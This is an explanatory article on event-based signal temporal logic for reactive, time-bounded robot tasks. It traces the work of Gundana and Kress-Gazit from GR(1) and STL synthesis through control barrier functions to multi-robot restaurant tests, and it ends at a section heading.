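# Event-based signal temporal logic for robot tasks: the work of David Gundana and Hadas Kress-Gazit

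## Reactive robot tasks and timed robot tasks before 2021

Event-based signal temporal logic (Event-based STL) is a formal language for robot tasks such as "when the alarm sounds, be within 1 unit of the point (5, 5) within 10 seconds". The robot has no control over the alarm, which may sound at any moment, several times, or never. David Gundana and Hadas Kress-Gazit, roboticists at Cornell University, published the language in 2021, along with a method that turns a formula into motion commands for one or several robots. In the preprint, Gundana and Kress-Gazit (2020), in *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks*, write the alarm task as

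G(alarm ⇒ F[0,10](‖x − (5, 5)‖ < 1))

Here x is the robot's position, G means "always", and F[0,10] means "at some moment between 0 and 10 time units from now". The units in the paper are time steps, but they can also be seconds.

Synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a formula like this one. Before 2021, the two halves of the alarm formula mostly belonged to different branches of synthesis. Event-based STL combines parts of the branch that handled events without a clock and the branch that handled deadlines but, in its fastest form, didn't handle events.

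### Linear temporal logic and GR(1) synthesis

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences in which propositions, such as "the robot is in region 3" or "the alarm is on", are true or false at each position. A formula combines propositions with "not", "and", "or" and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". "Next p" holds at one position if p holds at the following position. "p until q" holds if q is true now or at some later position and p is true at every position before that. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means that "eventually not p" is false. Operators can also be nested, so "always eventually p" means that p is true infinitely often. This formula can specify a patrol if p means that the robot is in a region it must keep revisiting.

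To plan with such a formula, a computer needs a finite representation of it, usually a Büchi automaton. This is a graph with a start state, edges labeled with combinations of facts, and some accepting states. A run follows edges that match the sequence, and the automaton accepts the sequence if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. The automaton's size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller, according to Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. If only the robot moves, the planner combines the automaton with a map of which region leads to which, then searches the resulting graph for a path into a loop that contains an accepting state. The robot follows the path and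 repeats the loop forever.

When a robot's right move depends on an event such as an alarm, it needs a strategy rather than a fixed path. A strategy is a rule that gives the robot's next move for anything its sensors might report. For full LTL, finding one takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar published an algorithm for a fragment called General Reactivity (1), or GR(1), that runs in time polynomial in the number of states. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas applied GR(1) to robot motion planning in *Where's Waldo?* (2007), where the robot read its sensors only on entering a new region. Their 2009 paper, *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, let the robot react while moving between regions and added actions other than motion, such as switching on a camera.

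A specification in this framework has the form φₑ ⇒ φₛ, which means that if the environment meets the assumptions φₑ, the robot meets the requirements φₛ. Both sides consist of initial conditions, rules for how the state may change from one step to the next, and goals that must "always eventually" hold. Because the specification is an implication, it is also true when the environment violates φₑ, and in that case it guarantees nothing about the robot's behavior.

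The synthesis algorithm treats the specification as a game. At each step the environment sets the sensor values in any way the assumptions allow, and then the robot moves. If the robot can win whatever the environment does, the algorithm extracts an automaton that encodes the winning strategy. Otherwise it reports that the task is unrealizable, which may point to a mistake in the rules. Kress-Gazit and colleagues encountered this in 2009 with a simulated robot that herds dogs, cats and mice. One rule made the robot start herding any cat it sensed unless it was already herding a mouse. Another made it start herding a dog when it sensed one, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. They had overlooked the case where a dog and a cat appear at the same moment, so the algorithm produced no automaton until they rewrote the cat rule.

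The winning automaton is purely symbolic, so the framework also needs controllers to move the robot. It divides the workspace into convex polygonal regions and gives the robot a feedback controller for each crossing between neighbouring regions. Each controller works from any starting point in its region. During execution, the robot reads its sensors, finds the matching successor state in the automaton, and runs the controller that takes it to the region named in that state.

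The closest thing to the alarm task in these papers is an ambulance in *Where's Waldo?*. Two drones search regions 1, 3, 7 and 8 for injured people, and a ground vehicle waits in region 10. The vehicle has one input proposition per search region, helpᵢ, for "someone in region i needs help". The assumptions are that no call is on at the start, that a call stays on until the vehicle reaches the region, and that it then goes off. The vehicle must stay put while there is no call, and for each search region it has the goal

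always eventually (in region i, or no call from region i).

Since a call cannot turn off by itself, the vehicle can only meet this goal by driving there. Synthesis took 60 seconds and produced an automaton with 282 states.

GR(1) can express "after the call, eventually go there", but it does not limit how long the drive may take. A vehicle satisfies the formula whether it arrives after a minute or after a day. "Next" does not help much, because it counts positions in a sequence, and how long a position lasts depends on the size of the cell and the speed of the robot. An engineer could sample the world at a fixed rate and add propositions that count ticks. But every extra proposition can double the number of states, and in 2009 an automaton with 50,000 states already took about an hour on a desktop computer. For teams of robots, Kress-Gazit and colleagues assumed that tasks had no timing constraints,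 such as a requirement that two robots reach a room at the exact same time.

### Signal temporal logic

In the later review *Synthesis for Robots*, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) write a mail robot's task in several languages. The GR(1) version is roughly "if you sense a package, deliver it to office B or C; otherwise go to the mail room". The version in signal temporal logic (STL) is "deliver the package to office B or office C within 5 time units". The STL version has a deadline, but it does not depend on whether the robot senses a package.

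Maler and Nickovic introduced STL in 2004. It describes continuous signals, such as a robot's path, whereas LTL describes sequences. Each basic condition in an STL formula is defined by a predicate function h(x), which takes the robot's state and returns a number that is zero or more exactly when the condition holds. For the alarm task, h(x) = 1 − ‖x − (5, 5)‖. Its value is 1 at (5, 5), 0 on the rim of the disc, and −4 at (9, 8), which is 5 units from the center.

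The temporal operators carry intervals, measured from the moment t at which one evaluates the formula:

- F[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at some moment between t + a and t + b.
- G[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at every moment between t + a and t + b.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ holds if φ₂ becomes true at some moment in that window and φ₁ is true until then. (Definitions differ on whether φ₁ must hold from t or only from t + a. Gundana and Kress-Gazit use t + a.)

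STL has no "next" operator, because continuous time has no next moment, but it gives a path a score as well as a pass or fail. The score, called robustness, is the largest value of h in the time window for "eventually" and the smallest for "always", so a robot that stops in the middle of the disc scores higher than one that only touches the rim.

One established way to control a robot from an STL formula is mixed-integer optimisation. The planner divides the time up to some horizon into steps, and a solver chooses the whole path at once. For "be in the disc within 10 seconds", with one step per second, the planner adds eleven 0-or-1 variables. The robot must be in the disc at any step whose variable is 1, while a large constant in the inequality removes that requirement when the variable is 0. Another constraint makes the variables add up to at least 1. The solver therefore chooses the arrival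 time and route together, and it can find the best solution if the robot's dynamics and the conditions are linear or convex.

These problems are NP-hard, and as Tumova and colleagues explain, the number of 0-or-1 variables grows with the complexity of the formula, the fineness of the time steps and the length of the path. To respond to change, a robot has to solve the problem repeatedly as it moves, carrying out only the first command each time. Gundana and Kress-Gazit considered this hard to do in real time, especially around moving obstacles, and built on a method that needs less computation.

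### Deadlines as shrinking sets

The cheaper method uses control barrier functions (CBFs), which come from the study of safety. Take a robot with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, and choose a function b(x, t) of state and time. The safe set at time t contains all states with b(x, t) ≥ 0. Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, call b a valid CBF if, at every state in the safe set and at every time in the period considered,

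sup over u of [(∂b/∂x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u)] + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b(x, t))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the fastest rate at which the robot can make b rise, counting both its own motion (the bracket) and the drift of the set itself (∂b/∂t). In words, there is always some input that keeps b from falling too quickly, and the limit on falling gets stricter as b gets smaller. On the boundary, where b = 0, b may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always applies an input meeting this condition therefore never leaves the set.

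In plain safety problems the set stands still. Lindemann and Dimarogonas let it move, and that is where the deadline comes from. In their first example a robot starts at (0, 0) and has to come within 5 units of (10, 0) at some moment between 5 and 15 seconds. They choose

b(x, t) = (10 − t/3) − ‖x − (10, 0)‖

so the safe set is a disc around the target with a radius of 10 − t/3. At the start the radius is 10 and the robot sits exactly on the rim. At 15 seconds the radius is 5, and the disc coincides with the region the task asks for. A robot that has stayed inside the disc all along is then where it should be, on time. No planner ever worked out a route.

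For a robot that simply moves at the velocity it receives (ẋ = u), the condition turns the deadline into a minimum velocity toward the target at each moment. The rim closes in at 1/3 unit per second, so a robot on the rim must approach the target at least that fast. With α(r) = r², the choice the paper suggests, a robot 1 unit inside the rim has enough margin to drift outward at up to 2/3 unit per second.

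The general method is to keep b at or below h whenever the formula requires h to be non-negative. "Always" requires this throughout the interval, "eventually" requires it at one moment in the interval, and "until" combines one requirement of each kind. Since the controller keeps b non-negative, h is also non-negative at those times.

Most tasks have several parts, each with its own barrier function b₁, …, bₚ, and the robot has to keep all of them non-negative, which is the same as keeping their minimum non-negative. The minimum has kinks, though, and the CBF condition needs derivatives. So Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace it with a smooth function,

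b = −ln(exp(−b₁) + … + exp(−bₚ))

which is never larger than the true minimum. If b is non-negative, every bᵢ is too. The price is some caution. With two functions that both equal 1, the formula gives about 0.31. With two that both equal 0.5 it gives about −0.19, so it rules out a state in which both parts of the task are fine.

A bigger problem arises when parts of a task require the robot to be in different places at different times. Suppose a robot must visit the neighbourhood of (0, 0) between 5 and 15 seconds and stay near (100, 100) from 55 to 60 seconds. If both barrier functions stay in the sum, the safe set eventually becomes empty. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore remove each function when its interval ends, so in this example they remove the first at 15 seconds.

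At each sampling instant, the controller then has to find the smallest input that meets the CBF condition. This is a convex quadratic program with one variable per robot input (two for a robot that moves in the plane), however long the task is. In *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2021) turn the same idea into a decentralised control law for several robots whose dynamics affect one another.

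The guarantee assumes that inputs have no upper limit. A real robot with a top speed of 0.2 units per second would fall behind the rim in the example above, regardless of the formula. Tumova and colleagues still call finding valid CBFs under input limits a difficult and open problem. In *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compute the safe sets from a backup control strategy during execution instead of defining them beforehand.

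### Events on one side, deadlines on the other

The barrier method as it stood could not have handled the alarm task, for two reasons. First, its formulas join "always", "eventually" and "until" statements with "and". They contain no "or", and "if the alarm sounds, go" is logically the same as "no alarm, or go". Second, the controller switches barrier functions off at times determined by the intervals in the formula, so the whole schedule is known before the robot starts. The schedule cannot include a response to an alarm whose time is not known in advance.

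GR(1) synthesis had the opposite limitation. It could handle any number of events but not timing constraints. There was already some theoretical work on synthesis from timed logics, and one group had used mixed-integer optimisation for STL tasks with a bounded, possibly hostile environment. But no method had combined uncontrolled events with the time-based control that barrier functions offer, which needs little computation. Gundana and Kress-Gazit combined the Büchi automaton from LTL with the shrinking sets from Lindemann and Dimarogonas, and measured a task's timing from the event that triggers it.

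## The 2021 language and how it becomes robot control

Event-based STL has separate formulas for the robots, the events and the task. In the 2021 paper Gundana and Kress-Gazit define them with three rules, where a vertical bar separates one permitted form from the next:

φ ::= μ | ¬μ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂

α ::= π | ¬α | α₁ ∧ α₂

Ψ ::= G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | G(α ⇒ Ψ) | G(φ ⇒ Ψ) | Ψ₁ ∧ Ψ₂

The first rule covers conditions on the robots. Each μ is a predicate such as "within 1 unit of (5, 5)", with its own predicate function h(x). The second rule covers events. Each π is a true-or-false signal, such as a fire alarm, a person entering the workspace or a user command. The third rule combines conditions and events into a task Ψ. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

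The new form is G(α ⇒ Ψ). It holds if, at every moment t, either α is false or Ψ is true when measured from t. The time limits in Ψ therefore start at the event. If the alarm sounds for an instant at 40 seconds, the robot must be in the disc at some point between 40 and 50 seconds. If the alarm never sounds, the formula holds whatever the robot does. An alarm that rings from 40 to 60 seconds starts a new ten-second window at every moment in between, so a robot that visits the disc at 41 seconds and never returns violates the formula.

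The trigger can also be a condition on the robot. For example, two rules can make the robot patrol between rooms A and B: whenever it is in A, it must be in B within 30 seconds, and vice versa.

The 2021 language allows "or" in events but not in what the robot must do. An engineer can write "if the smoke alarm or the fire alarm sounds" because the second rule allows "not" in front of any event formula, and "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)". The first rule allows "not" only in front of a single predicate, so an engineer can't write "go to exit 1 or exit 2". Gundana and Kress-Gazit (2022), in *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, attribute this limit to the underlying barrier method and remove it.

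Temporal operators can nest only through implications. G(A ⇒ G(B ⇒ F[0,10] μ)) is allowed, and means that once A has happened, every later B requires a visit within 10 seconds. "Reach the disc within 10 seconds, then stay for 5" is not allowed, because it needs an "always" inside an "eventually". The closest allowed version is F[0,10] μ ∧ G[10,15] μ, which requires the robot to be in the disc from 10 to 15 seconds, regardless of when it first arrives.

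### Before the robot moves

The barrier functions from the previous section need a starting point and a starting time. With an alarm, neither is known in advance, so the method prepares a template for each predicate and fills in the blanks later:

cbf(x, t) = h(x(t)) − h(x(t₀)) + h(x(t₀)) · (t − t₀ − a)/(b − a)

Here t₀ is the moment of activation and [a, b] is the interval in the formula. The template is easier to read if one asks when it is zero or more. This happens exactly when

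h now ≥ h at activation × the share of the window still left.

A robot that is 6 units short of its goal when the window opens must be no more than 3 units short halfway through.

Suppose the robot is at (0, 0) when the alarm sounds. It is 7.07 units from (5, 5), so h = 1 − 7.07 = −6.07. The template requires the robot to be within 7.07 units of (5, 5) when the alarm sounds, 4.04 units after 5 seconds and 1 unit after 10 seconds, so the robot has to average at least 0.61 units per second. If it started at (5, 2), 3 units away, it would have to average at least 0.2 units per second.

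The next step removes the time bounds. F[0,10] becomes plain F, and a proposition p stands in for the predicate, with the interval [0, 10] stored alongside it. The alarm task turns into the LTL formula

G(alarm ⇒ F p)

which Spot, an existing software tool, translates into a Büchi automaton. For this formula the automaton has three states: a start state s₀, an accepting state s₁ and a state s₂ for "the alarm has sounded and the robot has not arrived yet". The only way from s₂ back to an accepting state is a transition that needs p to be true. Nothing in the automaton refers to coordinates or seconds, so moving the disc or changing the deadline leaves its structure as it was.

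### While the robot moves

At every sampling instant, the program checks which events are on and which predicates hold. It works toward completing one active transition of the automaton at a time, and selects a new one only if an event has changed or the active transition's label has become true.

To choose a path, the method first discards every transition that contradicts the events currently sensed, then finds the shortest remaining path to an accepting state that lies on a loop. If several paths are equally short, it prefers the one whose next transition needs the fewest predicates to be true, since each of those requires a barrier function. The search uses only the current events, unlike GR(1) synthesis, which solves a game to find a response to every later event.

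In the alarm task, the automaton stays in s₁ until the alarm sounds while the robot is outside the disc. It then moves to s₂, and the program selects the transition back to s₁, which requires p to be true. The program therefore activates the barrier function for p and sets t₀ to the current time and x(t₀) to the current position. When h reaches zero, p is true and the automaton returns to s₁.

The barrier functions then become motion through a small optimisation for each robot i:

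minimise ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖ over the inputs the robot can produce, subject to the CBF condition.

The condition applies to the smooth minimum of all the barrier functions active for that robot. The nominal input ûᵢ points toward a goal point in the safe set at the robot's maximum speed. Lindemann and Dimarogonas used the smallest input that satisfied the condition, which lets a robot stay near the boundary of the safe set as the set shrinks. Here the robot moves at full speed unless the condition forces a change, so it will often arrive before it has to.

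A team of robots shares one central automaton, which determines which predicates must become true next. Control is decentralised, with each robot solving its own optimisation for the barrier functions that concern it. Gundana and Kress-Gazit assume that each robot knows where the others are but not their goals or inputs. To avoid a collision, a robot has to account for how fast the gap to another robot is closing, which depends on both robots' velocities. Each robot knows only its own velocity, and they don't say what it assumes about the other's.

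The method also assumes that the robots are holonomic, meaning they can move directly in every degree of freedom, including sideways. The task must not be violated at the start, and each event must last longer than the sampling period, or the robot could miss it.

### What the printed template covers

The template suits "eventually" because it equals h at the end of the window. For "always", the barrier function must stay at or below h throughout the window, and whether the template does this depends on where the robot is when the window starts.

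If the robot already meets the condition, the template is safe but much stricter than the task. For example, two robots might start 1 unit apart and have to stay more than 0.3 units apart for 30 seconds. Halfway through, the template would still require 0.65 units between them. If the interval never ended, the template would always keep them at least as far apart as they were at the start.

If the robot does not meet the condition when the window opens, the template allows the violation and requires h ≥ 0 only at the end. The program also activates the template too late to help, at t₀ + a, when the robot should already be in place. One of Lindemann and Dimarogonas's examples includes the earlier guidance that the template lacks. A robot has to stay within 10 units of (10, 5) from 5 to 15 seconds, and they use a curve whose radius falls from 20 to 10 in the first 5 seconds to bring the robot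 in before the interval starts.

The 2021 paper gives only one template, though Gundana and Kress-Gazit may well have used something different for "always". "Always" conditions do get barrier functions, because the total for the simulation below is correct only if it includes the collision rules. The 2022 paper gives the same template for every proposition and adds that it is valid for their system and predicates but may not be for others.

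The automaton has a related gap, because the paper defines p as true whenever h ≥ 0, whatever the time. Suppose the task is F[5,15], which requires the robot to reach a region between 5 and 15 seconds, but the robot crosses the region at 2 seconds and then leaves. By this definition, p becomes true and the automaton moves on, although the visit was too early to count. Similarly, a rule for the first 30 seconds applies indefinitely once its time bounds are removed. The paper does not describe a separate check of the clock for either case.

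Combining barrier functions creates another problem. With a = 0, each template starts at 0, and the smooth minimum of two zeros is −0.69. A robot that receives a new goal while a collision rule is active therefore starts slightly outside the combined safe set, where the standard argument does not apply. This is a gap in the printed argument, though it may not matter much in practice, since the robots in the tests below completed their tasks. Lindemann and Dimarogonas avoid it in their two-condition example by starting the functions at about 10 and 9.

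### Messages to the user

Before the run, the program checks every transition of the automaton for predicates that cannot be true at the same time, such as one robot being in two discs that don't overlap, and warns the user of a possible conflict if it finds any. The check ignores timing, so it also flags pairs of goals whose deadlines are far enough apart that the goals don't conflict. A second check lists the combinations of events for which some state has no outgoing transition, which can happen when one event requires something that another rules out.

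During the run, the program compares how far each robot still has to go with how far it could travel at top speed in the time left. In the alarm example, a robot limited to 0.5 units per second can cover 5 units in 10 seconds, which leaves it 6.07 units short, so the program sends the user a message as soon as the alarm sounds.

With this template the optimisation fails at the same moment, because the rim moves inward at 0.61. Gundana and Kress-Gazit include the distance check because other templates might start with a larger set and shrink it faster later. The optimisation could then keep finding inputs for a while after the deadline had become impossible to meet.

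The distance check covers one predicate at a time. Two goals can each be within reach but require the robot to move in opposite directions, and the combined optimisation may then have no solution. If so, the program stops the robots and reports the problem.

### Four simulated robots

The simulation had four robots in an open space. Each had to get within 0.5 units of a first goal during a fixed window, and then respond to one of two events within 10 time units.

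| Robot | Start | Top speed per axis | First goal | Window | Event and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.7 | (3, 1) | 0 to 10 | "approach": get within 1 unit of (6, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (3, 2) | 5 to 15 | "align": turn to face the −x direction |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.65 | (3, 0) | 0 to 10 | "approach": get within 1 unit of (6, 2) |
| 4 | (0, 2.75) | 0.8 | (3, 2) | 0 to 10 | "align": turn to face the −x direction |

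Every pair also had to stay more than 0.3 units apart for the first 30 time units. This requirement adds six collision rules to the four first goals and four responses, for a total of 14 predicates and 14 CBFs.

Robots 1 and 3 had to swap sides on the way to their goals, and robot 3 changed its path to avoid robot 1. By time 10, all four robots had reached their first goals. Robot 2 arrived well before the template's deadline of 15, although its barrier function only switched on at 5. The robots sensed "approach" at about 12 and "align" at about 14. Gundana and Kress-Gazit report that all four completed their tasks without a collision.

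The automaton had 281 states and 21,121 transitions, which is large for a task with four robots and two events. It took 75 seconds to build on a quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory, but the computer only has to build it once. Computing the controls for all four robots took about 0.07 seconds per step, which is within the 0.1 seconds available when the simulation runs at 10 steps per second.

The check before the run gave one warning, that the robots might violate the task if "approach" came before robot 1 or robot 3 had reached its first goal. In the simulation, "approach" came afterwards.

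### Two iRobot Creates

The physical test used two iRobot Creates, small floor robots with two driven wheels. A Create isn't holonomic because it cannot move sideways, and the 2021 paper doesn't explain how the velocities from the optimisation became wheel commands. For the robots in their 2022 paper, Gundana and Kress-Gazit used feedback linearisation, a standard method for this conversion.

The task had four parts:

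- Robot 1 must come within 0.5 units of (−2, 1) between 0 and 15 seconds.
- Robot 2 must come within 0.5 units of (2, 1) between 1 and 16 seconds.
- Whenever the alarm sounds, robot 1 must come within 0.5 units of (0, −1) within 10 seconds.
- The robots must stay more than 0.5 units apart for the first 25 seconds.

In one run the alarm never sounded. Both robots went to their goals and stayed there, and the automaton remained in an accepting state. In the other run the alarm sounded at about 17 seconds, after robot 1 had finished its first goal. The robots changed direction to avoid each other, robot 1 went on to (0, −1), and the program gave no warnings during the run.

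### If the alarm comes early

The check before the run had revealed a harder case, which neither run included. If the alarm sounds before robot 1 has reached (−2, 1), the robot has two goals at once, and the two discs do not overlap.

Suppose the alarm sounds at the start, when robot 1 is at (−1, 0), halfway between the two discs and 0.91 units from the edge of each. At 0.3 units per second, it could enter one disc after about 3 seconds, turn round, and enter the other after about 9. The deadlines are 15 and 10 seconds, so the robot could meet both.

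The method doesn't look for this route. Both barrier functions are active and start at zero, and each then requires the robot to move closer to its own disc. The discs lie in opposite directions, so no velocity satisfies both requirements. The optimisation therefore has no solution, and the program stops the robot, even though the task is quite easy.

Part of the problem is that the automaton has no coordinates, so it includes transitions that require both predicates to be true at once, even if this would put a robot in two places. Choosing the shortest path can favor such a transition over two separate steps.

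Gundana and Kress-Gazit call the method "sound but not complete", meaning that any control it returns is correct, but it may find no control even when one exists. They also say that, because the robots' speeds are limited and disturbances are unknown, they cannot guarantee before a run that the robots will complete the task. *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Gundana and Kress-Gazit, 2023) describes this as a trade-off for faster computation, since CBFs lack the guarantees of methods that optimise a whole stretch of path. For conflicting goals, the 2021 paper suggests using a rule to decide which goal to serve first, and the 2022 version adds such a rule.

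## Choices, warnings and changes during execution, 2022 to 2024

To allow tasks such as "when the alarm sounds, go to exit 1 or exit 2 within 10 seconds", Gundana and Kress-Gazit add "or" (written ∨) in two places in their 2022 paper, between conditions on the robots and between whole tasks:

φ ::= μ | ¬μ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂

Ψ ::= G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | G(α ⇒ Ψ) | Ψ₁ ∧ Ψ₂ | Ψ₁ ∨ Ψ₂

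If "exit 1" and "exit 2" stand for predicates on the robot's position, the task is now

G(alarm ⇒ F[0,10](exit 1 ∨ exit 2))

The position of "or" relative to "always" changes what the robot may do. G[0,10](A ∨ B) lets a robot move between adjoining rooms A and B as long as it is in one of them at every moment. G[0,10] A ∨ G[0,10] B requires it to stay in the same room for the full ten seconds.

### Moving the choice into the automaton

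A barrier function for "A or B" would be the larger of the two functions for A and B. The maximum has kinks, just as the minimum does, so the method of Lindemann and Dimarogonas would need a smooth approximation of it. In *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022) note that the gradient of such an approximation is zero at some points. If a robot is exactly halfway between two exits, for example, a small step toward exit 1 is an equal step away from exit 2, and the two effects cancel. The controller then can't find a velocity that keeps the robot inside the shrinking safe set, even though reaching either exit would complete the task.

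Wiltz and Dimarogonas keep the exact maximum, which has kinks, and solve several small optimisations that use its smooth pieces. Their formulas contain no events, and they exclude tasks that require the robot to look ahead.

Gundana and Kress-Gazit deal with "or" without changing the barrier functions. Their program splits each transition label of the Büchi automaton at every "or", so that "exit 1 or exit 2" becomes two separate ways of taking the same transition. Any conditions still joined within one of these are joined by "and", which the barrier method can handle. The program picks one and activates only its barrier functions.

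### How the program picks

At every time step, the program finds the automaton states that fit the current events and predicates. It then lists every path, without repeated states, to an accepting state that the robot could keep revisiting if the events didn't change. From the first transitions of these paths, it chooses the one that needs the fewest predicates to be true, breaking ties by the largest worst-case score.

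The score is called instantaneous robustness. If a predicate is already true, its score is h(x), the margin before it becomes false. If it is false, its score is the spare time:

spare time = deadline − now − distance to the goal region ÷ top speed

In the paper's example, one of two robots must come within 1 unit of (1, 1) within 20 seconds of a request. Five seconds after the request, robot 1 is at (0, 0) and robot 2 is at (3, 3). Both have a top speed of 1 unit per second. Robot 1 is 0.41 units from the edge of the target area, so it has 20 − 5 − 0.41 = 14.59 seconds to spare. Robot 2 is 1.83 units away and has 13.17 seconds to spare. The program sends robot 1 because it has more time to spare.

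The paper gives 13.59 and 11.17, which don't follow from its formula. Measuring to the center of the disc instead of its edge would give 13.59 for the first number, but 12.17 for the second. Robot 1 wins with any of these numbers.

The ranking puts the number of predicates first, so the score only breaks ties. If robot 1 could serve a request alone but can no longer arrive in time, while robots 2 and 3 could easily serve it together, the program still selects robot 1 under the rule as printed.

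The score also mixes units, since h is usually a distance and spare time is in seconds. Suppose one option has a clearance of 0.4 meters and 12 seconds to spare, and another has 0.5 meters and 2 seconds. Their worst scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the program chooses the second. If clearance is measured in centimeters instead, the clearances are 40 and 50, the worst scores become 12 and 2, and the program chooses the first.

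The 2022 method keeps the left side of an "until" active while the robot works on the right side, because a transition that is instantaneous in the automaton takes the robot time to carry out. For example, suppose a robot has to stay close to a customer until they reach the dining room. The transition only requires the robot to be at the dining room, so a program that activated only that predicate could leave the customer behind.

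Each predicate also records the event that starts its clock. For the nested task G(A ⇒ G(B ⇒ Ψ)), this event is "A and B". This gives the right starting time if A is still on when B begins. If A ended before B began, "A and B" never becomes true and the clock has no starting time, although the formula still requires a response to B.

### Conflicting goals and walls

The 2021 method could stop a robot that had two goals in different places, even when it had plenty of time to visit both. The 2022 paper adds a rule for active goals that don't overlap in space but have overlapping time windows. The program scores every order of visiting them, using the full length of each route, and sends the robot toward the first goal in the best order.

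For the robot midway between two discs in the previous section, the rule sensibly puts the alarm first, because that order has the better worst score, 5.9 against 0.9. If the robot answers the alarm first, it arrives there with about 7 seconds to spare and at the other disc with about 5.9. If it goes to the other disc first, it has about 12 seconds to spare there but only 0.9 at the alarm's disc.

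But as printed, the rule changes only the nominal input. The optimisation still has to satisfy the barrier functions of both goals at once, which is impossible in this example. For the order to help here, the program would also have to suspend or loosen the later goal's barrier function, a step the paper doesn't describe. The computation needed to score every order also grows quickly, since three goals have 6 orders and five have 120.

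The 2022 method also works in buildings. The user supplies a map of the walls and a roadmap, which is a graph of routes connecting all areas. The robot aims for the nearest point that satisfies all its active predicates, and if a wall is in the way, the nominal input follows the roadmap at top speed. This makes the robot less likely to get stuck against a wall. However, the barrier functions in the paper still use straight-line distance, and they start at zero. A robot whose only way out of a room leads away from its goal would break the barrier condition with its first step, so the implementation presumably includes something the formulas omit.

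### Three pre-failure warnings

The 2022 paper extends the distance check from 2021 into three kinds of pre-failure warning, which reach the user before any violation.

- **Too little time.** Some score for the chosen transition is negative, so the robot cannot reach all of its active goals by their deadlines.
- **Too little margin.** A barrier function for something that must always hold falls below a preset threshold. The robot is still in its safe set, but a moving obstacle could push it out.
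- **Trouble if an event changes.** The program looks at every transition out of the current state, including those that need different events. If one of them would give the robot conflicting goals that it cannot reach in time, the user gets a warning and a suggestion of how much extra time would fix it.

The third kind of warning is new in substance because it concerns something that has not happened. The paper illustrates it with a host robot in a restaurant. When a customer arrives, the robot must reach them within 25 seconds and then stay close until they get to the dining area, between 25 and 60 seconds after their arrival. Suppose the first customer arrives at time 0 and the robot is leading them to the dining area at time 35. If a second customer arrived at that moment, the robot would have to finish with the first and meet the second by time 60. If the robot is too far from the dining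 area to do both, the program warns the user, even though a second customer may never arrive. If the robot is nearly there, the program gives no warning.

### The restaurant tests

The full restaurant has one host, two to four cleaning robots and two to four server robots. When a seated customer makes a request, one cleaning robot and one server have 20 seconds to come within 1 unit of the customer. All robots must stay more than 0.05 units apart and more than 0.1 units from the walls. Gundana and Kress-Gazit simulated eight versions on a quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory. In the table, a "transition formula" is one of the separate "and" formulas left after the program splits every label.

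| Customers | Robots | Preparation (s) | Automaton states | Transition formulas | Slowest step (s) | Slowest step with warnings (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 17 | 2,434 | 0.059 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.4 | 17 | 4,422 | 0.075 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.8 | 17 | 7,090 | 0.107 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.9 | 41 | 45,958 | 0.086 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 7 | 15.6 | 41 | 150,718 | 0.322 | 1.898 |
| 3 | 9 | 54.7 | 41 | 398,950 | 0.706 | 5.902 |
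| 4 | 5 | 48.3 | 97 | 1,155,274 | 0.398 | 6.256 |
| 4 | 7 | 1,266 | 97 | 7,361,046 | 3.102 | 81.172 |

Adding customers increases the computation far more than adding robots does. With two customers, going from five robots to nine adds less than half a second of preparation. With five robots, adding a third customer multiplies the number of transition formulas by 19, and adding a fourth multiplies it by another 25. The number of states depends only on the number of customers, because each customer adds an event the automaton must track.

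Adding robots greatly increases the computation when there are many customers, because the number of possible assignments multiplies. Two cleaning robots and two servers form 4 pairs that could answer a request, so there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign pairs to four simultaneous requests. With three robots of each type, there are 9 pairs and 9⁴ = 6,561 ways to assign them.

The largest version took 21 minutes to prepare, of which Spot, the tool that builds the automaton, took 28 seconds. The program spent most of the rest converting the transitions into a form that it can evaluate quickly. It converts all of them in advance, including those that a run may never use, but it only has to do this once for each automaton.

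The time per step is a more serious limit. With two customers, five robots can receive new commands about ten times a second. In the largest version, one step with warnings can take 81 seconds, far longer than the 20-second deadline for a request. The warnings are slow because the program computes a worst-case score for every combination of events, and each new event doubles the number of combinations. Without warnings, the slowest step takes 3.1 seconds, which is still long for robots that must avoid each other.

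For comparison, Gundana and Kress-Gazit calculate that BluSTL, a mixed-integer tool for STL, would need 7,150 constraints for the version with five robots and two customers. They give no running time for BluSTL, so this figure indicates the size of the problem but not how much faster their method is.

They also ran the task on five small wheeled robots called Anki Vectors, with one customer in the waiting area and two who could make requests. A person drove another robot by remote control to play the customer. The host robot met the customer and led them to the dining area. When the customer did not follow, the host had to wait, which could have made it miss its deadline. While the host was on its way, the program warned that the robot might not have enough time if another customer arrived. Each step took 0.123 seconds on average, or 0.199 with warnings.

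### Changing the task during a run

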